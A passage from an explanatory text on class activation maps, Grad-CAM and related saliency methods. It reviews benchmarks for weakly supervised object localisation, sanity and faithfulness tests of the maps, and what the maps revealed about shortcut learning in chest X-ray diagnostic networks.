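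Here $B_n$ is the annotated box for image $n$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each method uses one cut-off for the whole dataset. For outlines, the measure is pixel average precision (PxAP). At each cut-off, precision is the share of bright pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are bright. PxAP is the area under the precision-recall curve traced as the cut-off varies, so it doesn't require choosing one.

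The group tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset with each of three networks (VGG, Inception and ResNet50), and kept the combination that did best on the small labelled set. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours. The table gives averages over the three networks, and the successors' figures are differences from CAM in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet (MaxBoxAcc) | CUB (MaxBoxAcc) | OpenImages (PxAP) |
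|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Trained on the labelled images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |
| Blob at the image centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |

No method beat CAM on all three datasets, and the best overall average, for Hide-and-Seek, was 0.2 points above CAM's. Individual results differed much more than the averages. On the bird dataset, Hide-and-Seek scored 4.9 points above CAM with ResNet50 but 4.4 points below it with Inception. The erasing methods tended to do better with settings that erased less, which suggests that erasing itself may not help.

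The last row makes CAM's results look less impressive too. A fixed blob in the middle of every picture, regardless of what the picture contains, comes within 11 points of CAM on ImageNet. On birds, the blob beat 66% of the runs with random settings.

One possible objection is that 30 random draws cover CAM's two settings far better than SPG's eight. The group also gave all methods the same training, which was sometimes shorter than in the original papers. ADL's combined score for class and box on birds fell from the published 52.4% to 39.2%, which the group attributes to the training. But with the class given, ADL's box accuracy was 75.6%, close to the published 75.4%, so the shorter training seems to have hurt the classifier and not the boxes. The result is also more credible because some of the group had helped to invent ADL and CutMix, and so had little reason to want it.

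The conclusion held when the group changed the scoring. They had first scored each training run at its best point, but decided that this rewarded luck because localisation accuracy fluctuates a lot early in training. In an extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) scored the end of each run instead. They also averaged box accuracy over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 rather than using a single threshold, a measure called MaxBoxAccV2. CAM now had the highest overall average, 64.5, and the other five methods scored between 0.5 points (CutMix) and 3.7 points (ACoL) lower. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL did improve classification, by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average, so some of the published gains in localisation probably came from better classification.

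### Using the boxes for training

If a method needs location labels to choose its settings, researchers could just as well train on those labels. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network on them to predict whether each position lies on the object. On birds it reached 92.0%, compared with 70.8% for the best weakly supervised average. Birds are an easy case, since one labelled image per species gives 200 examples of a bird. On ImageNet the simple network needed eight to ten labelled images per class to outperform CAM.

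This baseline originally used all the labelled images for training, which left none for choosing its settings. In the extended version of the paper, Choe and colleagues held out a fifth of these images to choose the settings, then trained the final model on the full set. The baseline still beat CAM by 3.2 points on ImageNet, 5.9 on OpenImages and 14.2 on birds. Choe and colleagues recommend training on a few location labels whenever any are available, and using plain CAM when there are none.

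Some recent work follows that advice. In one experiment in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026), ordinary training gave a MaxBoxAccV2 of 58.8%. Adding boxes for 400 images raised it to 63.1%, and adding boxes for the full training set, ten times as many images, raised it only to 66.3%.

Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, drew the opposite lesson. Someone who has only image labels cannot tune on bounding boxes, let alone choose the cut-off on the test set, as MaxBoxAcc does. When they selected models by classification accuracy and set the cut-off automatically from the map, localisation accuracy dropped considerably, partly because localisation often peaks early in training and then declines while classification keeps improving.

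Their alternative is to have existing software draw rough boxes on the validation images and to tune on those. They report accuracy comparable to tuning on human boxes. However, one of their three box generators was trained on human boxes from other images, so tuning with it still depends indirectly on human location labels. Murtaza and colleagues also found, from published code, that some researchers were still choosing models on the test set years after the 2020 study. Papers still differ in the scores they report. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses the 2020 code and MaxBoxAccV2, whereas *Region-CAM* (2025) reports the older combined scores for class and box and notes that its results depend on the cut-off.

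### Transformers and borrowed knowledge

The larger gains since then came with different networks, such as vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and link them all through attention layers. TS-CAM (2021) combined the attention map, which tends to cover the whole object, with a map for the class. On ImageNet, TS-CAM found an adequate box for 67.6% of images when given the class. Attention maps have the opposite fault to CAM's, though, and often spill into the background.

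Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Pro2SAM*, corrected the edges with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general program for outlining objects. They trained a transformer on image labels to produce a rough map. They then prompted SAM with a grid of points to outline everything it could find in the picture, and kept the outline that overlapped best with the rough map. SAM helped most when the box had to be tight. On birds, the rough map alone reached an IoU of 0.5 in 97.4% of images but 0.9 in only 8.7%. With SAM, the figures were 95.7% and 48.4%.

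*TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) builds on DINOv2, a transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains fewer than 800,000 new weights on top. A small module divides the image patches into foreground, background and ambiguous regions. Training rewards the module when the foreground is enough to identify the class and penalises it when the background reveals the class.

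The table compares these methods by the share of images with an IoU of at least 0.5, given the correct class. The earlier method GenPromp (2023) combines CLIP, which places images and text in a common space, with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| Method | Pre-training beyond ImageNet | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM with VGG16 | none | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| TS-CAM | none | 67.6 | 87.7 |
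| GenPromp | images with text | 75.0 | 98.0 |
| Pro2SAM | over 1.1 billion object masks | 77.8 | 95.7 |
| TriLite | 142 million unlabelled images | 77.9 | 98.5 |

These older CAM figures somewhat understate its performance. With tuned settings and the best cut-off, Choe and colleagues got up to 65.3% on ImageNet and 73.2% on birds. Against those results, the newest methods lead by about 13 points on ImageNet and 25 on birds, still far more than any lead in the 2020 comparison. Sabaghi and Oramas claim the best results to date, but they leave Pro2SAM out of their table. Their method and Pro2SAM are level on ImageNet when the class is given. When the program also has to name the class, Pro2SAM, helped by a large separate classifier, is ahead (66.9% against 65.5%).

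Much of the gain comes from the pre-training. When Sabaghi and Oramas put the same module on a transformer trained with ImageNet labels, it scored 71.7% on ImageNet, 4.1 points above TS-CAM with the same type of transformer. Switching to DINOv2 added another 6.2 points. This fits the duck argument. Class labels can't show that feet belong to the duck and water doesn't, but a model that has seen millions of other pictures may have learned which patches go together. "Weakly supervised" now describes only the labels for the dataset at hand. Pro2SAM in particular depends on a model trained on object outlines, which the task was meant to do without.

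### Good boxes and good explanations

All these scores measure agreement with boxes or outlines that people drew, and a map can lose accuracy even when it locates the object correctly. Sabaghi and Oramas found that when a branch hides part of a bird, their map correctly leaves out the branch, which splits the bird in two and makes the box too small. Drawing one box around all the pieces raised accuracy on birds by 0.7 points.

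The mismatch is more serious when the map is meant to explain a decision. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, a map that highlights the water correctly shows what the network uses but fails the box test, while a map that covers the duck passes but hides the flaw a user would most want to know about. The newest methods illustrate the problem because their maps are no longer part of the classification. TriLite computes the class and the map in separate branches, and its map shows a foreground that isn't tied to a particular class. In Pro2SAM, a different network names the object. Their boxes are better than CAM's, but the values in their maps do not add up to the class score, as the cells of a CAM do.

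The same caution applies to low scores. Choe and colleagues also tested methods designed to explain decisions by tracing the class score back to individual pixels. On OpenImages, CAM averaged 60.5 and the best of these methods averaged 57.5. SmoothGrad, which averages the results over noisy copies of the image, scored 44.4, below the central blob's 46.7. SmoothGrad is therefore a poor way to find objects, but checking whether its maps match what the network computed requires other tests, such as removing the marked pixels and measuring how far the class score falls.

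## Grad-CAM: maps for networks without global average pooling

A class activation map needs one weight for each pair of unit and class. A network without global average pooling just before its final layer has no such weights, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain VGGnet. Networks for captioning images or answering questions about them have even more layers after their feature maps. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017) estimated the missing weights from gradients, so their method works without rebuilding or retraining the network.

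### Gradients in place of class weights

A gradient is the rate at which one number changes with another. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the score for "hen" by 0.02, the gradient is 2. Backpropagation computes this rate for every position of every feature map in a single pass back from the score. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) averages the gradients over each feature map and uses the average as the unit's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, as CAM does, and replaces negative values with zero. With $Z$ for the number of grid cells,

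$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The weight is an approximation, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and the layers after the feature maps may respond differently to a large one.

The approximation is exact for a network with global average pooling. The class score is $S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$, so the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position of map $k$, and its average, $\alpha_k^c$, is also $w_k^c/Z$. The Grad-CAM map is therefore the class activation map divided by $Z$, with negative cells set to zero. Rescaling the map for display removes the factor $1/Z$.

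The cut at zero does change the picture. In the earlier 2×2 example, class B had the map on the left, and Grad-CAM would show the one on the right (leaving out the constant):

$$M_B = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & -0.5 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the image, and report that maps without the cut located objects less well. But the zero point of a single map is partly arbitrary, so the choice of which cells to cut is also partly arbitrary.

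The score $S_c$ can be any output that has a gradient, such as the log probability of a caption. For the question "What color is the fire hydrant?", the map for the answer "red" covered the red lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

### Boxes, trust and a biased classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on the ImageNet contest's validation images with an ordinary VGG-16. They kept the regions above 15% of each map's maximum and drew a box around the largest one. The table compares Grad-CAM's error rates, in percent, with those of CAM on the rebuilt VGG. The last two rows, calculated from the others, give the percentage of correctly classified images that had a wrong box.

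| | Grad-CAM, ordinary VGG-16 | CAM, rebuilt VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 localisation error | 56.5 | 57.2 |
| Top-5 localisation error | 46.4 | 45.1 |
| Top-1 classification error | 30.4 | 33.4 |
| Top-5 classification error | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| Wrong box despite right class, top-1 | 37.5 | 35.7 |
| Wrong box despite right class, top-5 | 39.9 | 37.5 |

Grad-CAM had a lower top-1 error than previous methods on this task but not a lower top-5 error, so the abstract's claim that it outperforms them is only partly true. Its top-1 advantage comes from the better classifier, since CAM's boxes were right slightly more often when the class was right. The practical gain is that Grad-CAM placed boxes almost as accurately as CAM without retraining the network.

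For their studies with people, the group used a sharper version of the map. A Grad-CAM map for VGG-16 has only 14×14 cells, too coarse to show a cat's stripes. Guided backpropagation, an older method, computes the gradient of the score for each pixel and discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. It gives crisp outlines, but they look almost the same for every class. Multiplying the two pictures produces Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the fine detail of guided backpropagation with the class-specific location of Grad-CAM.

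In one study, 43 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looked at visualisations of photographs that each contained objects of two classes, and said which class each visualisation showed. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation alone. The gap is large, but 61.2% is not very high if workers had only the two classes to choose from, because guessing would then have given 50%.

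Another 54 workers compared visualisations from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. People could thus pick out the better network from the pictures, but guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect.

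The group also used Grad-CAM to diagnose a biased classifier. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on validation images but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the group added images of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, a retrained network reached 90%. Using a map as a hint about where to look for a fault is realistic. The improvement shows that the training images were at fault, but the experiment had no comparison group looking for the fault without maps, and counting the men and women would have revealed the same imbalance.

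### When averaging removes the evidence

Averaging the gradients loses nothing when they are equal across a feature map. Without global average pooling they usually differ, and the average can then discard information the network used. For example, a unit might have activations (3, 1) at two positions, with gradients (1, −1). If the feature map is followed by a single linear layer with no bias, the gradients are that layer's weights. The first position then adds 3 × 1 = 3 to the score and the second adds 1 × (−1) = −1, for a total of 2. But the average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by zero and the map is blank.

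The opposite error is also possible. With gradients of (3, −1), the average is 1 and the Grad-CAM map is (3, 1). The map marks the second position as evidence for the class, although that position lowers the score by 1.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the units:

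$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y).$$

In the example, this gives the correct values, 3 and −1. If the last feature maps go into one fully connected layer, the score is a sum of weights times activations plus a bias. Each gradient equals the corresponding weight, so the cells of the HiResCAM map add up to the score minus the bias. This is the CAM identity with a separate weight for each position.

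The guarantee holds only for maps made at the last convolutional layer of networks that end in one fully connected layer. Networks with global average pooling, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, are a special case in which CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map apart from the constant and the cut at zero. With two or more fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee. So the objection is decisive for a fairly narrow group of networks, and doesn't settle which map to prefer for the networks Selvaraju and colleagues set out to explain. Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to get networks on which the methods disagreed.

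On those networks they measured how far each map was from the locations the network used, across 20 object classes from the PASCAL VOC photographs. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class by definition, because the "locations used" are the same products that define HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's averages ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, which shows that its error is not confined to contrived examples.

Mechanical Turk workers compared the two maps, unlabelled, for 250 pairs of an image and a class. They judged which map was bigger, smoother, and more focused on the named object. They more often chose Grad-CAM as bigger for 16 of the 20 classes and as more focused on the object for 18. Grad-CAM also matched object outlines slightly better, with an average IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. A viewer who judges maps by how well they cover the object would therefore tend to pick Grad-CAM, the less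 accurate account of these networks.

### Scrambling the network

If a map explains a network, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests, which they applied to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and several other methods. (A saliency map is any map that marks the parts of an input that mattered for an output.)

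One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers. The group did this to Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, block by block from the top down until no learned weights were left, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. For the other test, the group shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

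Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. Guided Grad-CAM also failed, since it multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM's maps changed as the weights did, and they broke up into disconnected patches when the network had been trained on random labels.

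This result weakens the earlier studies of trust and class discrimination, because the workers saw Guided Grad-CAM rather than Grad-CAM alone. The difference between classes must have come from Grad-CAM, but the convincing detail came from guided backpropagation, which would have produced much the same picture with an untrained network.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure of change. One measure used, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness in two images. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps scored about as high on SSIM as those of the two guided methods, so by this measure they remained similar to the originals. Their smoothness may be part of the reason, because a grid of a few dozen cells enlarged to the size of a photograph contains little structure that could change.

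Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned these tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointing out that the usual test images contain one object in the middle. A good map of the trained network would mark that object, but a map of an untrained network might too, because even random filters respond to shapes. The two maps could then look alike even if nothing is wrong with the method.

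To separate the explanations, Yona and Greenfeld made tasks in which only part of the image determined the right answer. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation marked the espresso for a network trained on this task, but marked both photographs for an untrained network. It therefore passed the test, as it did on similar tasks with handwritten digits. The evidence is a set of example images, but a method that ignored the network could not have produced different maps for the trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a map must depend on the network, but they argue that the test is too weak to choose between methods.

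Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) add in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test favours noisy maps. SSIM contains a term for how closely two maps vary together, and that term is zero on average for two unrelated maps of random dots, so a method that drew random dots would pass with an almost perfect score. They also show that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the upper layers can't either, whether or not they are randomised, and a faithful map will leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation.

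The strongest evidence from Binder and colleagues is that two tests disagreed about guided backpropagation. It did worse than the plain gradient when they randomised the network's weights, but clearly better when they blurred parts of the image to check whether the regions marked by the map affected the prediction. Randomisation can reveal that a method ignores the network, but can't rank methods that depend on it.

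### Removing what the map marks

Blurring or covering parts of the image tests faithfulness more directly. If a map ranks the regions correctly, covering the highest-ranked ones should lower the class score quickly. Selvaraju and colleagues included an early version of this test. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time, recorded how the score changed, and compared the ranking of patches with the map's. The rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM, 0.21 for CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation. Even 0.25 is low for a method that is supposed to show which regions mattered. Grad-CAM's correlation was much higher, at 0.60, on a network that answers questions about images.

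In these tests, the score may fall because a photograph with black squares in it is unlike anything in the training set, not because evidence is missing. Retraining the network on the altered images, as the ROAR test does, avoids this problem, but the test is then of a different network.

Recent studies apply such tests mostly to vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A typical one has 196 image patches in a 14×14 grid and represents each by a list of numbers, called a token, which the attention layers update. To use Grad-CAM, researchers put the tokens of a late layer back in their places on the grid. Each element of the list then forms a map of its own, and the calculation continues as before. (In many transformers the class scores depend only on one extra "class token", so the gradients have to come from a layer where the patches can still influence it.)

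Attention rollout instead estimates how much of each patch reaches the class token. Each layer has a table that records how strongly each token draws on the others, and rollout multiplies these tables together. The result is the same for every class, but gradient-based versions weight the tables by their effect on one class's score.

*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) compares four methods by removing the 196 patches one by one, first from the highest-ranked down and then from the lowest-ranked up. If a ranking is faithful, the prediction should degrade quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the score is the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, scored 0.34. Two CAM-type methods, AGCAM and the paper's own BiCAM,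 scored 0.37 and 0.38.

On a two-class selection of PASCAL VOC images, rollout fell to 0.15 while the other three scored between 0.40 and 0.46. Rollout's low score is expected, because its maps do not distinguish between classes. The difference between the two CAM-type methods is less convincing. On ImageNet, AGCAM was slightly better at finding the most important patches, and BiCAM led because it ranked the unimportant ones better.

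The experiment removed patches by setting them to zero, and that choice can affect the outcome. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested maps from transformers on breast MRI scans using several ways of removing a region, and the ranking of the mapping methods changed substantially depending on which was used. Blocking the network's attention to a region, which leaves the image unchanged, separated the methods most clearly. Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted attention rollout were the strongest class-specific methods. Yet on scans without a lesion, these two had similar scores but noticeably different maps, so a good average score evidently does not establish which parts of a given image mattered.

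Some scores may carry no information. *HiLRP* (2026) ran 14 methods on 10 network architectures and examined Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure that removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the network's score matches the pixels' importance in the map. In every combination where the measure was defined, the result was indistinguishable from noise. The paper also found that no existing method was reliable on all families of vision transformer, partly because some families lack components that the methods require. Grad-CAM needs a final grid of features, and rollout needs explicit attention tables and a class token. The paper proposes a rival method, so its findings about the others need independent confirmation, but its result for Faithfulness Correlation weakens any claim based on that measure.

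### Whether maps help people predict a network

A faithful map may still be of no use to the person looking at it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. While learning, some also saw maps from only one of six methods, but nobody saw maps during the tests. A map therefore helped only if people learned a rule from it that they could apply to new images. Each group had about 30 people. A control group saw maps unrelated to the network, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention.

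The researchers chose three problems. One network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two families of leaves whose shapes even careful amateurs would find hard to tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the network's answer in the last test, and the ratio of the two groups' accuracy over all three tests.

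| Problem | Without maps | With Grad-CAM | Ratio over three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 54.1% | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for finding the husky network's bias, which supports Selvaraju and colleagues' use of it on images of doctors and nurses. Its effect on the leaves was not statistically significant, and no method helped on the foxes. Only SmoothGrad had a significant benefit on both huskies and leaves, although it had located objects less accurately than a central blob in Choe and colleagues' comparison.

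Faithfulness did not predict these results. Colin and colleagues measured it by how fast the class score fell when they removed the marked pixels, and some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful to people. The similarity of the marked regions in the two classes mattered more. Viewers learn nearly everything from a map that highlights the snow behind a husky, because they can see that it is snow, but they can't tell from a highlighted fox's ear whether the network used its size, its colour or the shape of its tip.

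Maps can also make people more confident than they should be. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three methods for networks designed to be interpretable, with nearly 1,000 participants. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation but without the class names, they picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. These figures are overall results, not specific to Grad-CAM. They suggest that seeing explanations for several classes side by side is safer than seeing only the one for the network's answer, which many people will accept even when the answer is wrong.

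## Chest X-rays: what the maps showed about diagnostic networks

A network that recognises pneumonia by something other than the lungs may miss a sick patient, which is more serious than recognising huskies by the snow behind them. Researchers have used heat maps of chest X-rays both to argue that a network detects disease and to show that it relies on something else.

### Six maps from CheXNet

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer DenseNet network to detect pneumonia. They used 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with disease labels extracted by software from written reports. On 420 test images, CheXNet had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for four radiologists, one of whom scored 0.442. The group had no independent diagnosis to score against, so it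 compared CheXNet with each radiologist in turn, and each radiologist with the other three and CheXNet. The scores therefore measure agreement among readers more than accuracy.

The paper presents class activation maps for six patients, captioned by one of the radiologists. For a patient with pneumonia in two parts of the lungs, for example, the radiologist wrote that the network correctly detected both. DenseNets end in global average pooling, so the bright cells are the ones that raised the score most. But six correct predictions can't show how often the maps fall on the disease, and Rajpurkar and colleagues did not measure this.

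One of the six patients had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. According to the caption, the network detected the abnormal lung, but it could have detected the tube instead. The map divides the image into only 7×7 cells, so it would probably be bright in much the same area either way. Even when a map of this kind highlights the right area, it can't show that the network used the right feature there. This matters to patients because a network that had learned to find tubes would miss a collapsed lung that nobody had treated yet.

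### The drop between hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues raised that warning about chest tubes in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Their main study used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained DenseNets on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new images from all three sources. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it (0.5 for guessing).

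| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse on X-rays from the other. Their smaller drops in performance on the Indiana images could be due to chance, because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

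The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test images, but did much worse on either hospital's images alone. This was because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled with pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the mixed images. Recognising the hospital is therefore very useful on mixed images, but it can't help a network rank patients from the same hospital.

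Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on mixed images and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on mixed images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The training sets differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals, so the results are strong evidence that the networks used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

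The group then used activation maps to find which parts of an X-ray identified the hospital. They trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. Because the softmax calculates each hospital's probability from the scores of all three, the group subtracted the other hospitals' maps from the NIH map. The result highlighted the corners of the X-rays. In individual images, the bright spot was often a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side.

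Parts of the image other than the token also helped identify the hospital. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues concluded that most regions of an X-ray contain information about where it was taken. They may be right, but the token may have influenced some of these cells too, because a cell in a deep network can depend on pixels far outside its own square.

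More importantly, the maps explain the network that identified hospitals, not the ones that diagnosed pneumonia. They show a clue that the pneumonia networks could have used. The evidence that those networks did use the hospital comes from the experiment with different pneumonia rates, which doesn't show whether they identified it by the token or by something else.

### Testing what the maps marked

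During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with the NIH's collection as the negatives. Their DenseNet did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

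Expected Gradients produced the maps. This method gives a value to each pixel instead of each grid cell, by adding up the gradients as a reference image gradually turns into the X-ray. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted the left-right markers, the bottom corners or the shoulders. These areas contain little information about COVID-19, but they differed between the sources.

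DeGrave and colleagues then altered the X-rays to check the maps. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds sharply. These are single examples, but they show that changing a region the maps highlighted changes the prediction, which the maps alone could not show. The maps were still useful for choosing which regions to change.

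The group also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. This network changed the density of the lungs, which is a sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. The diagnostic networks usually classified the altered images as the other class, so they may well have learned some real signs of COVID-19 along with the shortcuts.

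Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays had passed through the chest, at new hospitals. If either is related to the disease in both places, a network can use it and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues infer that real disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is plausible, but they measured only the half of the performance that disappeared on outside images, not how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

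### Shortcuts with no place of their own

A marker in the corner is easy to spot on a map because it has a location and has nothing to do with disease. Other shortcuts affect the whole image, so a map has no single spot to highlight. Zech and colleagues trained a network that separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient X-rays without error in 6,254 images. They later inspected the images themselves and discovered that the emergency department's system stored its X-rays with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was less common in the emergency department, so a diagnostic network could have exploited the reversal.

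The same applies to image contrast and sharpness, which Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, identified as possible shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. A network could judge the sharpness of an image from the edges of the ribs or lungs, and the map would highlight a medically reasonable area. Removing such shortcuts requires changing the training or the data. For example, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia network to ignore the direction of the X-rays, which improved its results at other hospitals.

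A coarse map can miss a shortcut even when the shortcut has a specific location in the image. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, coarse Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted relevant areas such as the lower lungs. Finer maps of the same network, computed from pixel gradients, also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the X-rays. The researchers did not remove these features to see if the diagnosis changed, so it is uncertain whether the network relied on them.

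### Maps against radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), with Rajpurkar as senior author, measured how well such maps locate findings, which the CheXNet paper had only illustrated. The study compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, lung lesions and support devices such as tubes. The X-rays came from CheXpert, a large public dataset. The journal version appeared in 2022.

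Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely human experts agree. The study measured average IoU with the reference outlines and a more lenient hit rate. The hit rate is how often a map's brightest pixel, or the one point a radiologist chose, lies inside the reference outline. The study applied each method to a combination of 30 networks and left out of the comparison any images on which the networks had missed the finding.

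Grad-CAM on a DenseNet generally did best, but in the preprint its IoU was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% by IoU and 66% by hit rate. Grad-CAM generally did worse when a finding was small, had a complex shape or occurred in several places. Its IoU was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partial collapse), but its hit rate was not significantly higher on any.

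A network can detect a finding accurately while its map locates it poorly, as happened with support devices. The networks detected these with an AUC of 0.969, but the maps' IoU was only 0.163, and the brightest pixel fell on a device just 36% of the time. Tubes and wires are thin, so a blurred map may peak just beside one that the network did use.

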